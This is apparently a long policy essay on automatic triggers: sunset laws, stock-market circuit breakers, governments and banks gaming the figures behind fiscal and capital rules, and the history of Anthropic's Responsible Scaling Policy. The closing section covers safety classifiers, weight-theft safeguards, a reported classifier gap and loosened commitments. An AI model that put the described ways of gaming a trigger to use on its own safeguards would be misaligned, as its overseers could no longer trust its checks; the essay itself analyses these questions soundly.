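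Kysar adds that Congress can correct a permanent law whenever it learns something new. Kysar's example is a ban on visits by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008. The example only weakly supports relying on repeal, because repeal took 15 years and an expiry date might have forced a vote much sooner.

The tax cuts and the cybersecurity law fit Kysar's account better. Congress kept most of the tax cuts, with little sign that evidence about their effects changed many votes, and businesses are still lobbying for the cybersecurity law even though almost everyone supports it. The phone records case fits Gersen's account, but the new information came from a leak, not from a review prompted by the expiry date. The date helped because reformers could threaten to let the power lapse, and its supporters were willing to give up part of it to save the rest.

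That condition was missing in 2004. Opponents of the weapons ban were happy to see it expire, so its supporters had nothing to offer them. It was also missing for most of the 2017 tax cuts, since the Republican majority could make them permanent without Democratic votes.

Gersen and Kysar disagree less about emergencies. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weakest for emergencies and experiments, partly because interest groups may disband once a crisis is over. The PATRIOT Act only modestly supports this exception. Congress revisited the law after four years but made most of the temporary powers permanent. The bulk collection of phone records had run on the president's authority since 2001. Two months after Congress made those changes, the surveillance court approved the collection under one of the powers that Congress had left temporary.

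## Do circuit breakers stop a panic or bring it forward?

Legislators know an expiry date years in advance, while traders may see a circuit breaker coming only minutes ahead. But if enough traders rush to sell before the halt, they can cause it. This probably happened in the United States in 1997 and in China in 2016, when a second halt would close the market for the day. There is much less evidence of this before the 15-minute halts of March 2020.

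### How a market-wide halt works

The American rule uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, as its indicator. The thresholds are falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, trading stops at 5,580, then again at 5,220 and 4,800.

The first two levels each halt trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day. They stop applying at 3:25 p.m., 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

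The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by US exchanges with advice from large trading firms, describes the steps in a trading halt. Before the market opens, the exchanges' shared data processor calculates the three levels. From 9:30 a.m. it receives a new index value every second. When the index crosses a level, the processor alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. After 15 minutes they hold auctions, which match the waiting orders to find a new price for each share, and trading resumes.

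### Exchanges had already closed in disorder in 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell by almost 23 percent. The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), by staff of the US market regulator, reports that on 20 October 1987 exchanges stopped trading in many shares because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating with one another, and rumours spread that some of the clearing houses that settle trades had failed.

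A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady reported in January 1988 that these stoppages had in effect been "ad hoc circuit breakers". It argued that markets would stop anyway in a bad enough crash, so it was better to plan and coordinate the stop beforehand. When regulators approved the first breakers, they said the breakers were not meant to stop prices from reaching new levels. A breaker can therefore succeed even if prices keep falling after the halt.

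One small stock market already had circuit breakers in October 1987. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that these breakers reduced the initial loss and the surplus of sell orders at the next day's opening, but did not change how far prices fell in the long run.

### Limits set in points shrank as the market rose

From October 1988, American exchanges halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. The Dow was then a little above 2,000, so these were falls of about 12 and 19 percent. The officials who recommended the limits expected quarterly reviews to keep the percentages roughly constant, but the point limits stayed the same for more than eight years while the Dow tripled.

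By late 1996 a fall of only 4.1 percent would have been enough for a halt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points early in 1997, but the Dow kept rising. (Fixed computing-power thresholds for AI can drift in the same way as training runs grow.)

On 27 October 1997, amid a financial crisis in Asia, the Dow's fall reached 350 points at 2:36 p.m. and triggered a half-hour trading halt. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and hit the second limit, which required a one-hour halt. Only 30 minutes of the trading day remained, so the market closed early with the Dow down 7.2 percent.

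The SEC staff concluded that the first limit was too low and the early close unnecessary. The first halt came after a fall of 4.54 percent. The Dow had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the firms the staff interviewed reported no panic selling. Most firms waited for the first halt to end. The early close was more costly, and one firm lost over $1 million because it could not close an options position in time. The next day the Dow fell at first, then finished 4.7 percent higher.

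In April 1998 the exchanges changed the limits to falls of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which ended the drift. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 percent and rebounded within minutes, without triggering a halt. Regulators then approved today's lower limits, and the exchanges replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The first threshold had gone from 12 percent to less than 5, then to 10, and then to 7.

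### Pausing single shares made some funds harder to price

After the flash crash, American exchanges also began pausing trading in individual shares. A large company's shares normally cannot trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

On 24 August 2015, after share prices fell heavily in China, this rule paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, trading in many of the underlying shares had paused or not yet started, so traders could not tell what the baskets were worth. Some funds fell much further than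 the shares they held.

The S&P 500 did not reach its 7 percent limit that day, but it was a poor measure of the market in the first minutes. It used prices from each share's main exchange, where many shares had not started trading, so it was partly based on Friday's prices. The index's publisher later switched to prices from all the exchanges.

### Why the prospect of a halt can make people sell

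Economists use the term "magnet effect" for a threshold's tendency to draw prices towards it. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) used a theoretical model to show how this could happen when traders bring their sales forward.

Suppose the market is down 5 percent, and trading halts if the fall reaches 7 percent. Several funds have to sell shares today. They would like to sell half now and half in the afternoon, when they expect more buyers. Selling half now would bring the fall to 6 percent, and trading would continue. But the funds fear that a halt will prevent the afternoon sale, so they sell everything now. There are too few buyers for all the shares, the fall passes 7 percent, and trading stops.

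Subrahmanyam also considers a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders move to the smaller market, which becomes more volatile, while the main market becomes calmer. A calmer main market therefore does not by itself show that a breaker has reduced volatility overall.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a magnet effect even in a model of a market that otherwise works perfectly. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism using two groups of investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow. The optimists borrow to buy more shares. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

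In the basic model, the breaker closes the market for the rest of the day. Optimists who still held shares bought with borrowed money could not sell them if bad news arrived, and might be unable to repay their loans. They therefore have to sell enough shares to clear their debt before the market closes. The pessimists will buy those shares only at a price that looks fair to them, so their valuation alone sets the price at the moment of the halt. The optimists foresee this and start selling earlier, so prices fall faster and move more sharply as the limit approaches.

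As a simplified example, suppose optimists own 90 percent of the wealth and value a share at $100, while pessimists value it at $80. Without a breaker, the price would be about $98, but at the halt it has to be $80, a gap of about $18. If each group owned half the wealth, the price without a breaker would be $90 and the gap would be $10. This is why the draft finds, surprisingly, that a breaker adds more volatility when there are fewer pessimists.

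The model also implies that regulators may set the limit too tight if they base it on price movements from before the breaker existed. They would underestimate how often the breaker will halt trading, because the breaker itself makes large falls more likely.

The model leaves out the main possible benefit of a halt, which is time to gather information when trading is disorderly. It also fits a closure for the rest of the day much better than a 15-minute pause, because optimists have less reason to sell before a halt if they know they can trade again soon.

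The American data from 1997 fit this distinction fairly well. Before the first halt, which lasted half an hour, the Dow came within seven points of the limit and then recovered about 70 points, and trading volume did not surge. After trading resumed, large companies' shares fell by 0.10 percent a minute, compared with 0.03 percent before the first halt. Nearly all the firms that SEC staff interviewed said the second limit had a strong magnet effect. The staff were more cautious, because the fall did not steadily accelerate and one event could not prove the cause.

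### China's breaker lasted four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5 percent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent, then reached the 7 percent limit seven minutes after trading resumed.

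On 7 January the index again reached both levels, and the whole trading day lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The two levels were only 2 percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had to act quickly, much as American traders did in 1997, when the limits were about 2.6 points apart. Chen, who teaches finance at MIT, said in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that a market as volatile as China's needs wider limits than the American market does. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

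People were also selling because the Chinese currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Shares kept falling later that month, after the breaker was gone. But neither problem explains why the index took only minutes to fall from the first level to the second on both days. The most likely explanation is a rush to sell before the breaker closed the market.

### The American breaker worked in March 2020, but was it needed?

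The American breaker halted trading four times in ten days at the start of the pandemic, each time at the 7 percent level.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of the halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices then became steadier, though a comparison with other days cannot show whether they would have done so without a halt.

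The group also found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent. Its best evidence is that the index fell 6.1 percent on 11 March without reaching 7, and 12.2 percent on 16 March without reaching 13. It took the index's continued fall after each halt at 7 percent as another sign that the threshold had not attracted prices, but this is weak evidence because the magnet effect concerns what traders do before a halt.

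Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, so traders had little time to rush to sell before trading stopped. On those days, futures contracts on the index had already fallen by their overnight limit of 5 percent. Only 18 March gives a reasonable test, because the market fell gradually for about two hours before the halt.

Researchers at WFE, a trade body for exchanges, looked more closely at trading around the four halts. They found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before a halt, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. After the halts, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative.

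Chen and colleagues studied futures trading between 2013 and 2020 and reached a different conclusion. They measured the market's distance from the next halt at each moment, so they could study many days without a halt. As the distance shrank, trading increased, sharp falls became more likely and volatility rose at an accelerating rate, as their model predicts. But a market close to a halt has already fallen a long way, usually because of bad news, which increases volatility with or without a breaker.

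The evidence from trading before actual halts is more direct, although it covers only four events and comes from the exchanges' own trade body. It suggests that a 15-minute halt at 7 percent has at most a weak magnet effect. The halts may still not have been useful. Chen told Vereckey that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the market neared the thresholds in March 2020, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

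The MWCB Working Group recommended keeping the rules, which had been a pilot since 2012, and the regulator made them permanent in 2022. In April 2025 new American tariffs led to a one-day fall of about 6 percent in the S&P 500, which was not enough to trigger a halt.

### South Korea kept reaching its limits in 2026

South Korea's circuit breaker has three levels, set at market falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent. According to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), the first two levels halt trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and the third closes the market for the day. Financial News (2026) reported that by mid-July 2026 the main index, the KOSPI, had triggered the first-level halt seven times that year, more than half of all such halts on record.

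The index moved differently after different halts. On 9 March it recovered slightly after a morning halt and was down 6.5 percent by mid-afternoon, according to Financial News' *KOSPI Falls 6% but Trims Losses After Circuit Breaker... KOSDAQ Down 5%* (2026). On 28 July it kept falling after the halt and closed down 10.8 percent, and the next day it reached the 8 percent limit again, according to Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026).

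South Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar. If futures on the main index move 5 percent for at least a minute, the exchange suspends computerised orders for baskets of shares for five minutes while other trading continues. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008, during the financial crisis.

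*Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports critics' concern that investors may rush to place orders before a sidecar starts, and that more orders then build up during the pause. The economist Shin Se-don replied that the market had been overheated and was bound to fall. The frequency of the halts doesn't show who is right, because a volatile year would produce more of them even without a rush to trade before they start (the magnet effect).

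The Korean sidecar threshold of 5 percent dates from 2001. Because it is a percentage, it kept pace with the rising index, but 5 percent moves became much more common in 2026. A threshold can therefore become too tight even when it is set in the right units.

*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposes basing halts on volatility instead of price, which reduces the side effects in its model. Chen proposes that regulators look for more direct evidence of disorderly trading. A volatility limit could still be automatic, but Chen's approach would require someone to judge whether trading was disorderly, perhaps within minutes.

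In Hong Kong, when the price of a major share moves too far within five minutes, trading in it continues for another five minutes inside a fixed price band instead of stopping.

### Why trading can stop without a decision

A trading halt needs no new decision because the index is updated every second and anyone can check it against the limit, whereas under Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Congress had to wait for an official estimate of the deficit.

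A 15-minute halt delays most trades without preventing them, so few people have a strong reason to fight it, and there is hardly time to organise an override. Because it ends at a fixed time, officials do not have to judge when the market is calm enough to reopen. Closing for the day is harder on traders, and China's regulator abandoned its rule after two such closures.

Even the American system depends partly on people. In March 2020 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the main market in index futures, learned of each breach on a conference call and then halted trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during these delays. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts had begun.

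The rule also relies on an index that a private company calculates. The company has data centres in New Jersey, Chicago and London, but the MWCB Working Group considered the index a single point of failure because no independent organisation could take over the calculation. The company said it would arrange an independent backup.

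## How do people change the number that fires the trigger?

A trader who wants to avoid a trading halt has little power over the S&P 500, because another company calculates it from public prices. Many other triggers depend on a number that comes from the government or bank they are meant to restrain. Gaming a trigger means changing the reported number, or what it covers, without changing the condition it is meant to measure.

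Governments and banks can change the number that fires a trigger in five ways. They can falsify the figure, move items outside the measure, make optimistic forecasts, redefine the indicator or threshold, or put off recording bad news. Only falsification is always dishonest, and the other four are often legal.

### A harsher penalty can make gaming more worthwhile

A simple illustrative model shows when gaming is worthwhile. Suppose a government's true deficit exceeds its limit by g. Shifting the reported deficit by d costs the government (k/2)d², where k reflects how hard the figure is to change. The cost rises with the square of d because a small shift is easy to hide, while a large one takes more tricks and more people. If the trigger applies, it costs the government C. To avoid it, the government must shift the figure by the full g, so gaming is worthwhile when (k/2)g² is less than C,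 or when g is less than √(2C/k).

If the limit is 3 percent of GDP, k = 2 and C = 1, a government gains by gaming its figures when its true deficit is up to 1 point over the limit. A government with a true deficit of 3.8 percent will therefore report 3 percent. If legislators make the consequence four times harsher, C becomes 4 and the range doubles to 2 points, so a government with a true deficit of 4.8 percent will game its figures too. To bring the range back to 1 point, legislators would have to make the figure four times as hard to change.

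This version leaves out real deficit cuts. Suppose the government can also make them, but a cut of any given size is three times as hard as a false adjustment of that size. The easiest way to close the gap is then to cover three quarters of it with false adjustments and the rest with real cuts. A harsher penalty would therefore lead to more of both.

### Argentina reported about a third of its inflation

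Argentina's inflation rose above 12 percent a year in 2006. Subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down, and in January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics office and dismissed the people who calculated the consumer price index. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) checks the official figures that followed against prices on supermarket websites.

From October 2007 to March 2011, Cavallo's software recorded the online prices of supermarkets in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela every day, for about 20,000 products per shop. Cavallo combined the prices into an index for each country, using official weights where possible, and compared it with the official index for the same kinds of goods. In Chile, online prices rose by 3.0 percent a year and the official index by 3.2 percent. Even in Venezuela, where inflation was high, the figures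 were close, at 27.4 and 29.4 percent. In Argentina, online prices rose by 20.1 percent a year and the official index by only 8.4 percent.

Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap. Prices from a second Argentine supermarket with richer customers gave a similar result, as did an index of only price-controlled goods. Cavallo also rebuilt the government's own basket of basic foods and found that its cost had risen by 91 percent, compared with the official figure of 31 percent.

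The official rate rose and fell with the online one, and taking a third of the online rate closely reproduced the official index. Cavallo infers that officials probably altered the overall figure at the end of the process, where only a handful of people would have seen the change, instead of altering thousands of individual prices. The false index also affected other statistics, including the poverty rate. Cavallo estimates that 25.9 percent of Argentines were poor in early 2011, compared with the official 9.9 percent.

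There is very strong evidence that the index was falsified, but weaker evidence that a trigger was the cause. A lower index reduced what the government owed on inflation-linked bonds. However, Cavallo thinks these savings were negligible compared with the damage, and that the government was more likely trying to hide a rise in inflation that it expected to be temporary. After that, each year of false figures made it harder to admit the truth.

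### Greece's deficits grew when outsiders checked them

Greece had a clearer reason to misreport, because a country needed a deficit of no more than 3 percent of GDP to join the euro. Greece reported 1.8 percent for 1999 and joined in 2001. In 2004, after a change of government, a review with Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, raised the 1999 figure to 3.4 percent. Among other errors, Greece had undercounted military spending and overstated the surplus of its social security funds.

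The problem came back within a few years. In spring 2009 Greece reported a deficit of 5 percent for 2008 and forecast 3.7 percent for 2009. By November 2010 those figures had been revised to 9.4 and 15.4 percent. Part of the 2009 revision reflected a real deterioration during the recession, which the government had been slow to admit. The 2008 revision is better evidence of misreporting, because that year was already over when Greece first reported its deficit.

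### Some governments borrowed without adding to their deficits

A deficit limit gives a government a reason to record spending as something else. Suppose it borrows €1 billion to cover the losses of a state railway. If it records the payment as a subsidy, its deficit rises by €1 billion. If it records the payment as a purchase of railway shares, its debt still rises by €1 billion but its deficit does not change. EU accounting rules allow this only when the government expects a market return on the shares, and outsiders find it hard to check whether it does.

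Economists call the difference between a year's rise in debt and that year's deficit a "stock-flow adjustment". Von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt*, studied these adjustments from 1980 to 2003 in the 15 countries that were EU members in 2003. They averaged 1.56 percent of GDP a year. Differences in timing should cancel out eventually, but by 2003 Greece's debt was 43 percent of GDP higher than its recorded deficits implied, and Germany's was 15 percent higher.

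They used the data to test a model by the economist Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti. In that model, governments use creative accounting more when obeying a rule would hurt them more, as in a recession, and less when being caught would hurt them more. If the model is right, governments should have started substituting the adjustments for reported deficits once the EU's fiscal rules became binding, which the study says happened in 1998.

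Before 1998, the correlation between adjustments and deficits was close to zero (−0.03). From 1998 to 2003 it was −0.53, so governments that reported lower deficits tended to add more debt in other ways. In a regression that allowed for earlier trends in debt, an extra 1 percent of GDP in adjustments went with a deficit about 0.25 points lower. Among governments that were running deficits and whose debt was likely to grow by more than 3 percent of GDP that year, the deficit was about 0.6 points lower. The effect was also much stronger for the part of the deficit due to the business cycle, as the model predicts.

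This is good evidence that governments were responding to the limit, because the pattern appeared only after 1998 and was concentrated where the limit was hardest to meet. But the evidence covers only six years under the rules, and the totals do not show which transactions were disguised spending. Finland had the largest gap, 64 percent of GDP, mostly because it invested its budget surpluses instead of repaying debt. The main results hold when Finland and the other countries that did this are excluded.

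Governments also used asset sales to meet the limit on debt. Von Hagen and Wolff cite Milesi-Ferretti and Moriyama, who found that governments preparing to join the euro reduced both their debts and their assets. A government that sells a building for €1 billion and repays €1 billion of debt reports less debt but is no richer.

### Euro countries forecast deficits just inside the limit

A government over its limit can avoid painful cuts by forecasting that it will soon be back under it. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, compared official budget forecasts with the results in 17 European countries. On average, the forecasts were too optimistic by 0.5 percent of GDP one year ahead, 1.3 percent two years ahead and 2.4 percent three years ahead.

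Before the financial crisis, euro countries only once forecast a deficit above 3 percent two years ahead, although they exceeded that limit more often than non-euro countries did. Among countries already over the limit, those in the euro underestimated the next year's deficit by 1.7 percent of GDP more than those outside it. For forecasts two years ahead, the difference was more than 2 percent of GDP.

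Governments in many countries expect booms to last, so optimism alone does not prove gaming. The comparison with non-euro countries is stronger evidence, because only euro members faced the threat of sanctions. But the data run to 2011 and so include the crisis, which hit several euro countries especially hard. Frankel and Schreger adjusted for the average effect of each year, but this does not account for the extra losses in countries such as Greece and Ireland.

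Some limits, including the Swiss and German ones, allow for recessions. Under these limits, a government whose forecast was too optimistic can also blame the economic cycle, and that excuse is hard to disprove even years later.

A rule can also make forecasts too gloomy. Earlier studies found that Canada overestimated its deficits between 1994 and 2004, perhaps to avoid missing its target of a balanced budget.

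### Poland cancelled bonds and changed its debt limits

Poland's constitution limits public debt to 60 percent of GDP, and a finance law added warning levels at 50 and 55 percent. When debt exceeded 50 percent, the government could not plan a larger deficit, relative to revenue, than the year before. When revenue fell short in 2013, parliament suspended this rule so the government could borrow more, and later abolished it.

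In February 2014, Poland's government took over 51.5 percent of the assets of the country's private pension funds, worth about 153 billion zloty. Most of these assets were government bonds, which the state cancelled. This immediately reduced recorded debt by roughly 8 percent of GDP. In return, the state became responsible for paying the pensions that the bonds would have helped to finance. Future state pensions do not count as public debt, so reported debt improved much more than the state's finances did.

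The government had a reasonable defence. Workers had been paying part of their contributions into the private funds, so the state had to borrow to pay existing pensioners, and it borrowed much of the money from those funds. A country without such funds could owe similar pensions but report less debt.

Parliament also set the thresholds in a new spending rule at 43 and 48 percent instead of 50 and 55, which offset most of the transfer's effect on that rule. But the constitutional limit stayed at 60 percent, so the government gained room to borrow under it. The transfer came months after the suspension of the 50 percent rule, so it looks at least partly like an attempt to escape the debt limits, even if there were other reasons for it.

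### American banks looked healthy until it was too late

In 1991, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, Congress passed a law requiring regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everything it owes. GAO's *Prompt Corrective Action*, a 2011 report by Congress's audit agency, explains that the law sorts banks into five categories. Under the rules then in force, a bank with capital below 4 percent of its assets was undercapitalised and had to submit a plan for raising more. If its capital fell to 2 percent or less, regulators generally had to close it within 90 days.

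The ratio comes from the bank's own accounts, so it depends on when the bank admits that its loans have gone bad. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital, a ratio of 5 percent. If it writes off $20 million of bad loans, it has $30 million of capital and $980 million of assets, a ratio of about 3.1 percent, and the law requires action. If it waits a year to write them off, it still appears well capitalised. (AI developers that test their own models have similar control over their results, and commercial pressure may affect how they judge the risks.)

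Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the threshold for action, and 270 of them failed. Another 25 banks failed without falling below it. Nearly half of the failed banks had spent two quarters or less below the threshold, which left little time to rescue them.

All 270 banks that failed after triggering the law caused losses to the deposit insurance fund, although the law was meant to prevent such losses in most cases. The median loss was 27.7 percent of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without triggering it. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the law reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. These comparisons don't measure one possible benefit of the law, which is that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds.

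Regulators usually had earlier warnings. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). But the watch list did not require regulators to act, and they often did nothing until shortly before the bank failed or its capital fell below the threshold. GAO found that measures of loan quality and of how easily a bank could raise cash helped predict failure, and it recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on these measures. Regulators raised the capital thresholds in 2013 but had not added any other kind of trigger by June 2015.

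The weakness reappeared in 2023. GAO found that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022, but both failed the following March. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of Silicon Valley Bank's bonds by nearly as much as its entire capital. Accounting rules let the bank keep most of those bonds on its books at their original cost because it said it would hold them until they matured. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the expected cost of the two failures at $22.5 billion and asks Congress to consider triggers that don't depend on capital. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

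These cases are stronger evidence of late measurement than of deliberate gaming, though the effect on the trigger was much the same either way. Some bankers surely delayed admitting losses, but GAO's figures do not separate them from bankers who followed the accounting rules or were surprised by a sudden crisis.

### Independent measurers help, but exposure alone may change little

Argentina is the best example of outside data revealing a false number. Its government threatened to fine or imprison economists who published their own inflation estimates, but it could not stop someone abroad from collecting prices from supermarket websites. The official index still stayed false for years after Cavallo and others exposed it, and the government kept using it to calculate payments on its bonds.

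International pressure was slow too. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found Argentina in breach of its duty to report accurate data in July 2011. In February 2013 it announced a formal censure (IMF 2013), the first against any member, as Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data* reported. A new government took office in December 2015, rebuilt the statistics office and began publishing a new index. The IMF announced the end of the censure in November 2016 (IMF 2016). The timing suggests the election mattered more than the censure.

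The statistics office's good reputation before 2007 did not protect it once ministers could replace its staff. Greece made its own office formally independent in 2010, and Eurostat accepted the office's revised figures that November. Both countries published better figures after these reforms, but both had just changed governments, and Greece depended on foreign lenders who were checking its accounts. The reforms probably helped, but two cases are too few to tell how much.

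There is more systematic evidence for fiscal councils, the independent bodies that check a government's budget plans. Frankel and Schreger found that among euro countries already over the deficit limit, official forecasts were less biased where an independent body published its own budget forecast. The difference was 2.7 percent of GDP for forecasts one year ahead and 2.8 percent for those two years ahead. No EU government in the study was legally bound to use the independent forecast, so publishing it may have been enough to embarrass ministers into making more realistic forecasts. But Frankel and Schreger acknowledge that governments that care about honest forecasts are also more likely to create such bodies, and some of the study's estimates are only weakly significant.

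Many countries that could benefit from a fiscal council still don't have one. Alonso and colleagues counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, fewer than half the number of countries with fiscal rules. Poland had promised to create one but had not yet done so.

Courts can order a government to stop, which statisticians and forecasters cannot do. Germany's constitutional court did so when it blocked the transfer of €60 billion in unused borrowing rights. Von Hagen and Wolff cite a 1996 study of 47 American states, in which Henning Bohn and Robert Inman found that balanced-budget rules significantly improved state budgets only when the rules were in the constitution and an independently elected supreme court enforced them. The result could partly reflect differences between the states themselves, but it fits the German case.

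Argentina has also lost in court over a statistical trigger. It had issued securities that paid out when economic growth passed a set level. In 2014 it changed the base year for measuring GDP, and reported growth for 2013 was just below that level. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered it to pay investors about €1.3 billion. Even with a contract that defined the calculation, the investors waited nine years for the ruling.

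### Honest revisions can look like gaming

Changing the base year is normally good practice, because old weights no longer match the economy. Statisticians in other countries regularly make similar changes without anyone gaining much. The Argentine change was suspicious because it saved the government a large payment and because the government's statistics were already distrusted.

Ordinary accounting can look suspicious as well. von Hagen and Wolff give the example of a government that covers a €90 deficit with a bond that pays no separate interest and repays €110. Its recorded debt rises by €110, which is €20 more than the deficit. Over the next four years, the government records €5 of interest in the deficit each year while the debt stays the same, so the difference disappears. Someone who looked only at the first year might accuse the government of hiding €20.

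People can also attack an accurate revision because it triggers an unwelcome consequence. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF, became head of Greece's new statistics office in 2010 and oversaw the revision of the 2009 deficit to 15.4 percent. Eurostat accepted the figure, but Greek critics accused him of inflating it to justify harsher austerity. Prosecutors pursued the accusation for years. Courts eventually cleared him of inflating the deficit but upheld a conviction for sending the figures to Eurostat without his board's approval. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial in the case over board approval.

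## What happened when AI developers neared their own thresholds?

Anthropic has the longest record of any AI developer that has made if-then commitments. It published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, put one set of safeguards in place early, and withdrawn its promise to pause.

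### Anthropic's first policy implied a pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched safeguards to models' capabilities. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place before its models needed them. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

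Anthropic's policy had an escape clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the first version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the clause to let itself lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was firmer than it was.

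Anthropic also loosened one of its triggers in October 2024. The 2023 policy had required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this threshold became a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation. In Kamin's terms, an adjusting trigger became an alarm bell. Anthropic had decided that the original level of this ability did not call for the stronger safeguards.

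The same revision extended the time allowed between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams little time to improve their methods. On an AI safety forum, one critic complained that employees would now design tests as they went along and that the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models, would judge the results. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not fully specified its tests either. Anthropic's list of changes does describe a move away from tests specified in advance.

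### Safeguards took effect in 2025 without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this.

Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a trial ends.

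The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes a model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic credits the policy with making it develop better classifiers. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, says that blocking dangerous requests needed work from many teams with other priorities, and that a public commitment gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky is less sure that this was the best use of so much effort.

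This is the best evidence that a voluntary trigger can change what a developer does, though it comes from the developer. The safeguards also had weaknesses. Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It argued that few employees could do this and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the model's restrictions. The company later disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

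### Version 3.0 dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped its promise to pause. It gave three main reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, as the biology tests showed, so reaching one did little to persuade governments or other companies to act. Politics had also moved towards competition and economic growth. And one company could not meet some of the higher security requirements alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, described its own highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

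The competition argument is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because its rivals would carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer study the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this had not happened yet.

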